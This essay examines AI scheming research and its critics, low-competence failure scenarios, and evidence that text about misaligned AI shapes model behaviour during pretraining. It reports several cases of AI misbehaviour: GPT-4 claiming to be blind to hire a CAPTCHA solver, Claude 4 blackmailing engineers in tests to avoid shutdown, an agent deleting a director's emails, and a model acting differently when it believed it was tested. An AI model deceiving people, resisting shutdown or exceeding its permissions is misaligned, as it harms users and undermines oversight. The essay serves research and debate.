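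The most damaging comparison came from inside the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. The ape researchers loved their animals, hoped for a historic discovery and wrote down the most impressive moments.

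Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He recorded every session and counted the signs. The videos showed that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting the right answers. One 16-sign "sentence" was just a repeated demand for an orange. The funding disappeared after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that assumes they have intentions. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down. The model wavers,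 which sounds sinister, but it might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise experiments rather than threat-model essays, but many of the experimenters learned what to look for from the essays. The critics note that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the papers, and that its members already believed very powerful AI was near. As far as the critics could tell, none of the main studies cited as evidence for scheming had been formally peer reviewed. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

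Some of these criticisms have held up better than others. The critics object, for instance, to the study by Needham and colleagues in which models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They point out that a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. That is a fair criticism of that study, but Schoen and colleagues later found that believing it was being tested changed how a model behaved. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a real event rather than a fictional dilemma, although it gave no sign of a hidden long-term goal.

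Defenders answer the charge of groupthink by pointing to how harshly people on the forums criticise each other. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that Yudkowsky's case for a more than 98% chance of takeover doesn't stand up to scrutiny, and raises the concern that his institute's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible. Christiano published 27 disagreements with "AGI Ruin", and titotal wrote a detailed critique of the "AI 2027" timeline model. The highest risk estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers was almost four million times the lowest. Transformer also credits the forums with quick, detailed, good-faith discussion, which it says is rare in traditional venues.

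I find this defence convincing against the claim that everyone agrees, but less so against the claim that the circle is small. A community can argue fiercely and still rarely hear from anyone who thinks it is asking the wrong question. The post attacking Yudkowsky's case says that Christiano, Carlsmith and others had already written up most of its content. These people disagree about how likely a takeover is but mostly accept that takeover is the right thing to argue about. Thorstad questioned more basic assumptions, but only after Open Philanthropy asked for a review.

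Outside referees would probably have caught some of the missing control conditions. However, peer review did not prevent the problems in ape-language research, where the Gardners published their early results with Washoe in *Science*, one of the most selective journals in the world. The field was corrected when Terrace decided to go back and count. Mainstream computer science also has its own insiders. *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024), written for a *First Monday* issue on AI and power, argues that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what people can say in the field's publications. Sending the essays to conferences would have brought them more outside readers, but those readers would not necessarily have been independent.

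### The failures nobody writes about

A small group of authors may also imagine only a small range of disasters. In March 2026, "The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios" criticised the best-known stories for overestimating human competence. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In "AI 2027" and several similar stories, the AI needs secrecy, brilliant planning and often an engineered disease or nanotechnology, because the people it faces are at least fairly competent. The essay suggests that these stories are written partly for sceptics who believe competent people could stop a dangerous AI. Few authors consider whether a moderately capable AI could do enormous harm to people who handle new dangers badly.

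The post gives examples of such bad handling. A programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward, so the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could, and the staff noticed only when training had finished because they had been asleep. An AI agent began deleting the emails of a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to a computer to stop it. The author then lists disasters that deserve more careful treatment, including these:

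- A government orders a company to switch off its safety measures because they slow it down.
- People openly help an AI that is visibly misaligned, because they like its goals or expect to profit.
- Someone leaks a company's technical secrets to a group with no interest in safety.
- A company doesn't use a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.
- Officials play down early warnings, even deaths.

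None of these needs an AI that can outwit everyone. The author says that Christiano's "What failure looks like" and Critch's production web come closest, but that neither treats incompetence as a major subject. Hobbhahn's chaotic scenario comes closer than either, since its companies keep using agents that they know deceive people.

Writers have a good reason to imagine an AI facing a careful civilisation. An AI that could defeat a careful civilisation could certainly defeat a careless one. But this argument leaves out weaker systems that could do great damage only because people are careless, and these might arrive sooner.

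Readers raised other objections. One pointed out that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the American government in "AI 2027" as competent. Another thought that widespread incompetence would also stop AI progress, which needs many things to go right. In this reader's example, bots fill the internet with scams, viruses and broken code, people return to paper, and factories mostly stop making AI chips. Life is miserable, but people survive and there is little large-scale AI research. A third reader hoped for a damaging near miss that would make organisations more careful. The author shared that hope and thought most futures that people survive probably include one.

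The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later supports the author's complaint, because the agents involved were far from superintelligent.

Lennard (2026) makes a related charge from outside the forums. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get extremely rich. Lennard's main targets are company bosses, who have more to gain from such talk than forum authors do. Still, the essays do concentrate on extinction and permanent loss of control, and contain little about people AI is already harming. Writing about one danger doesn't mean denying another, and "Gradual Disempowerment" is partly about wages and political power. But people who read only the best-known threat models would get a lopsided picture of what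 can go wrong.

This is the fault that peer review is least able to fix, because referees can only judge essays that someone has written. Review might even make the problem worse. The low-competence post raises the concern that people avoid these scenarios because they look ridiculous, and an anonymous referee gives them another person to worry about. Surveys of many kinds of failure help more. For example, Critch and Russell's decision tree makes it easier to notice a branch with no stories.

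### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, which can include essays about AI deceiving and overthrowing people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2025 that this could make models behave worse. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, it might learn that an AI is the kind of character that has bad goals, and developers then tell it that it is an AI.

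In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the danger was still "pretty hypothetical", but noted that the misbehaviour seen in models looks suspiciously like what people had described online. The writers might have predicted it correctly, researchers might be finding only what they look for, or the writing might have caused some of it. If the writing did cause some of it, that would undermine the essays' record as forecasts, because a prediction that comes true by influencing models is not evidence that its author understood them.

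Text has had this kind of effect in at least one documented case. Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea during pretraining. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The versions differed only in what they read about AI:

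- The baseline read ordinary web text.
- The filtered version read text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI.
- A third version read the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs chose the misaligned action.
- A fourth read the ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AIs chose the aligned action.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. A language model had written the scenarios from AI safety texts, including "AI 2027". In one based on that story, an AI designing its successor must choose whether the successor will be loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. The invented documents covered only the scenarios based on articles and similar sources. The researchers left the textbook-based ones out of the documents to see whether any effect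 would spread to them.

| Model | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly influenced these models. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including science fiction, so we can't use the improvement from filtering to estimate how much forum essays contribute. The added stories of misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook scenarios. These stories totaled 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to roughly 400,000 essays of 10,000 words (about 13,000 tokens) each, and raised the rate by six percentage points.

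Companies also train models further after pretraining, to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model pretrained with added stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the baseline, perhaps because its bad behaviour had become easier to train away. However, adding such stories only late in pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The aligned examples still helped after the further training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained with aligned examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training to measure how much the results varied by chance.

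AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", had already answered the charge in its post. It expects later training to matter much more than pretraining, and points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trains it to be, not like the Terminator. It calls one more story "a drop in the ocean" of everything models read. If the effect proves serious, it wants companies to clean their training data instead of asking the world to stop discussing the danger.

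A reader noticed a gap in their first point at the time. Later training can't cover every situation, and a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets something unfamiliar. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave little guidance on acting with tools. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI character to do, an expectation that most likely came from science fiction. Training it on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

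Pretraining may also affect how far later misbehaviour spreads. Using artificial tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared models that had seen different shares of misaligned answers in pretraining, then trained each to misbehave in one narrow area. On the easiest task, the share made little difference to how often the misbehaviour appeared elsewhere, but on the hardest it raised the rate from about 7% to 15%.

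Turner was right that what models read about AI can matter, but the evidence doesn't support asking authors to stop writing. Kokotajlo feared that people would use Turner's argument to blame those who warn about AI, and asked for a disclaimer. Turner at first called a disclaimer too defensive, then added a note saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions and that self-censorship wouldn't make enough difference. Another commenter argued that publishing could have been a mistake only if ordinary human text were safe and text about misaligned AI were the only danger, and that even then it was too late to keep such text out of the world after *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

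AI companies therefore have to do most of the work, and they can add good examples to their training data, label bad ones or leave some text out. Authors can help a little by asking web crawlers not to collect their pages, though not every crawler will comply. Some kinds of writing need more care than failure stories. Transcripts of a named model misbehaving give its successors a character to copy, and detailed accounts of how companies monitor their models could help a model avoid being caught.

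Peer review wouldn't have kept the stories out of the training data, since models can learn from journal articles too. It did help examine the charge, but only after the forums had. Tice and colleagues credit essays by Turner and Carlsmith, among others, with inspiring their experiments. They posted a draft of *Alignment Pretraining* on LessWrong and asked for criticism before submitting it to ICML, which accepted it in 2026.
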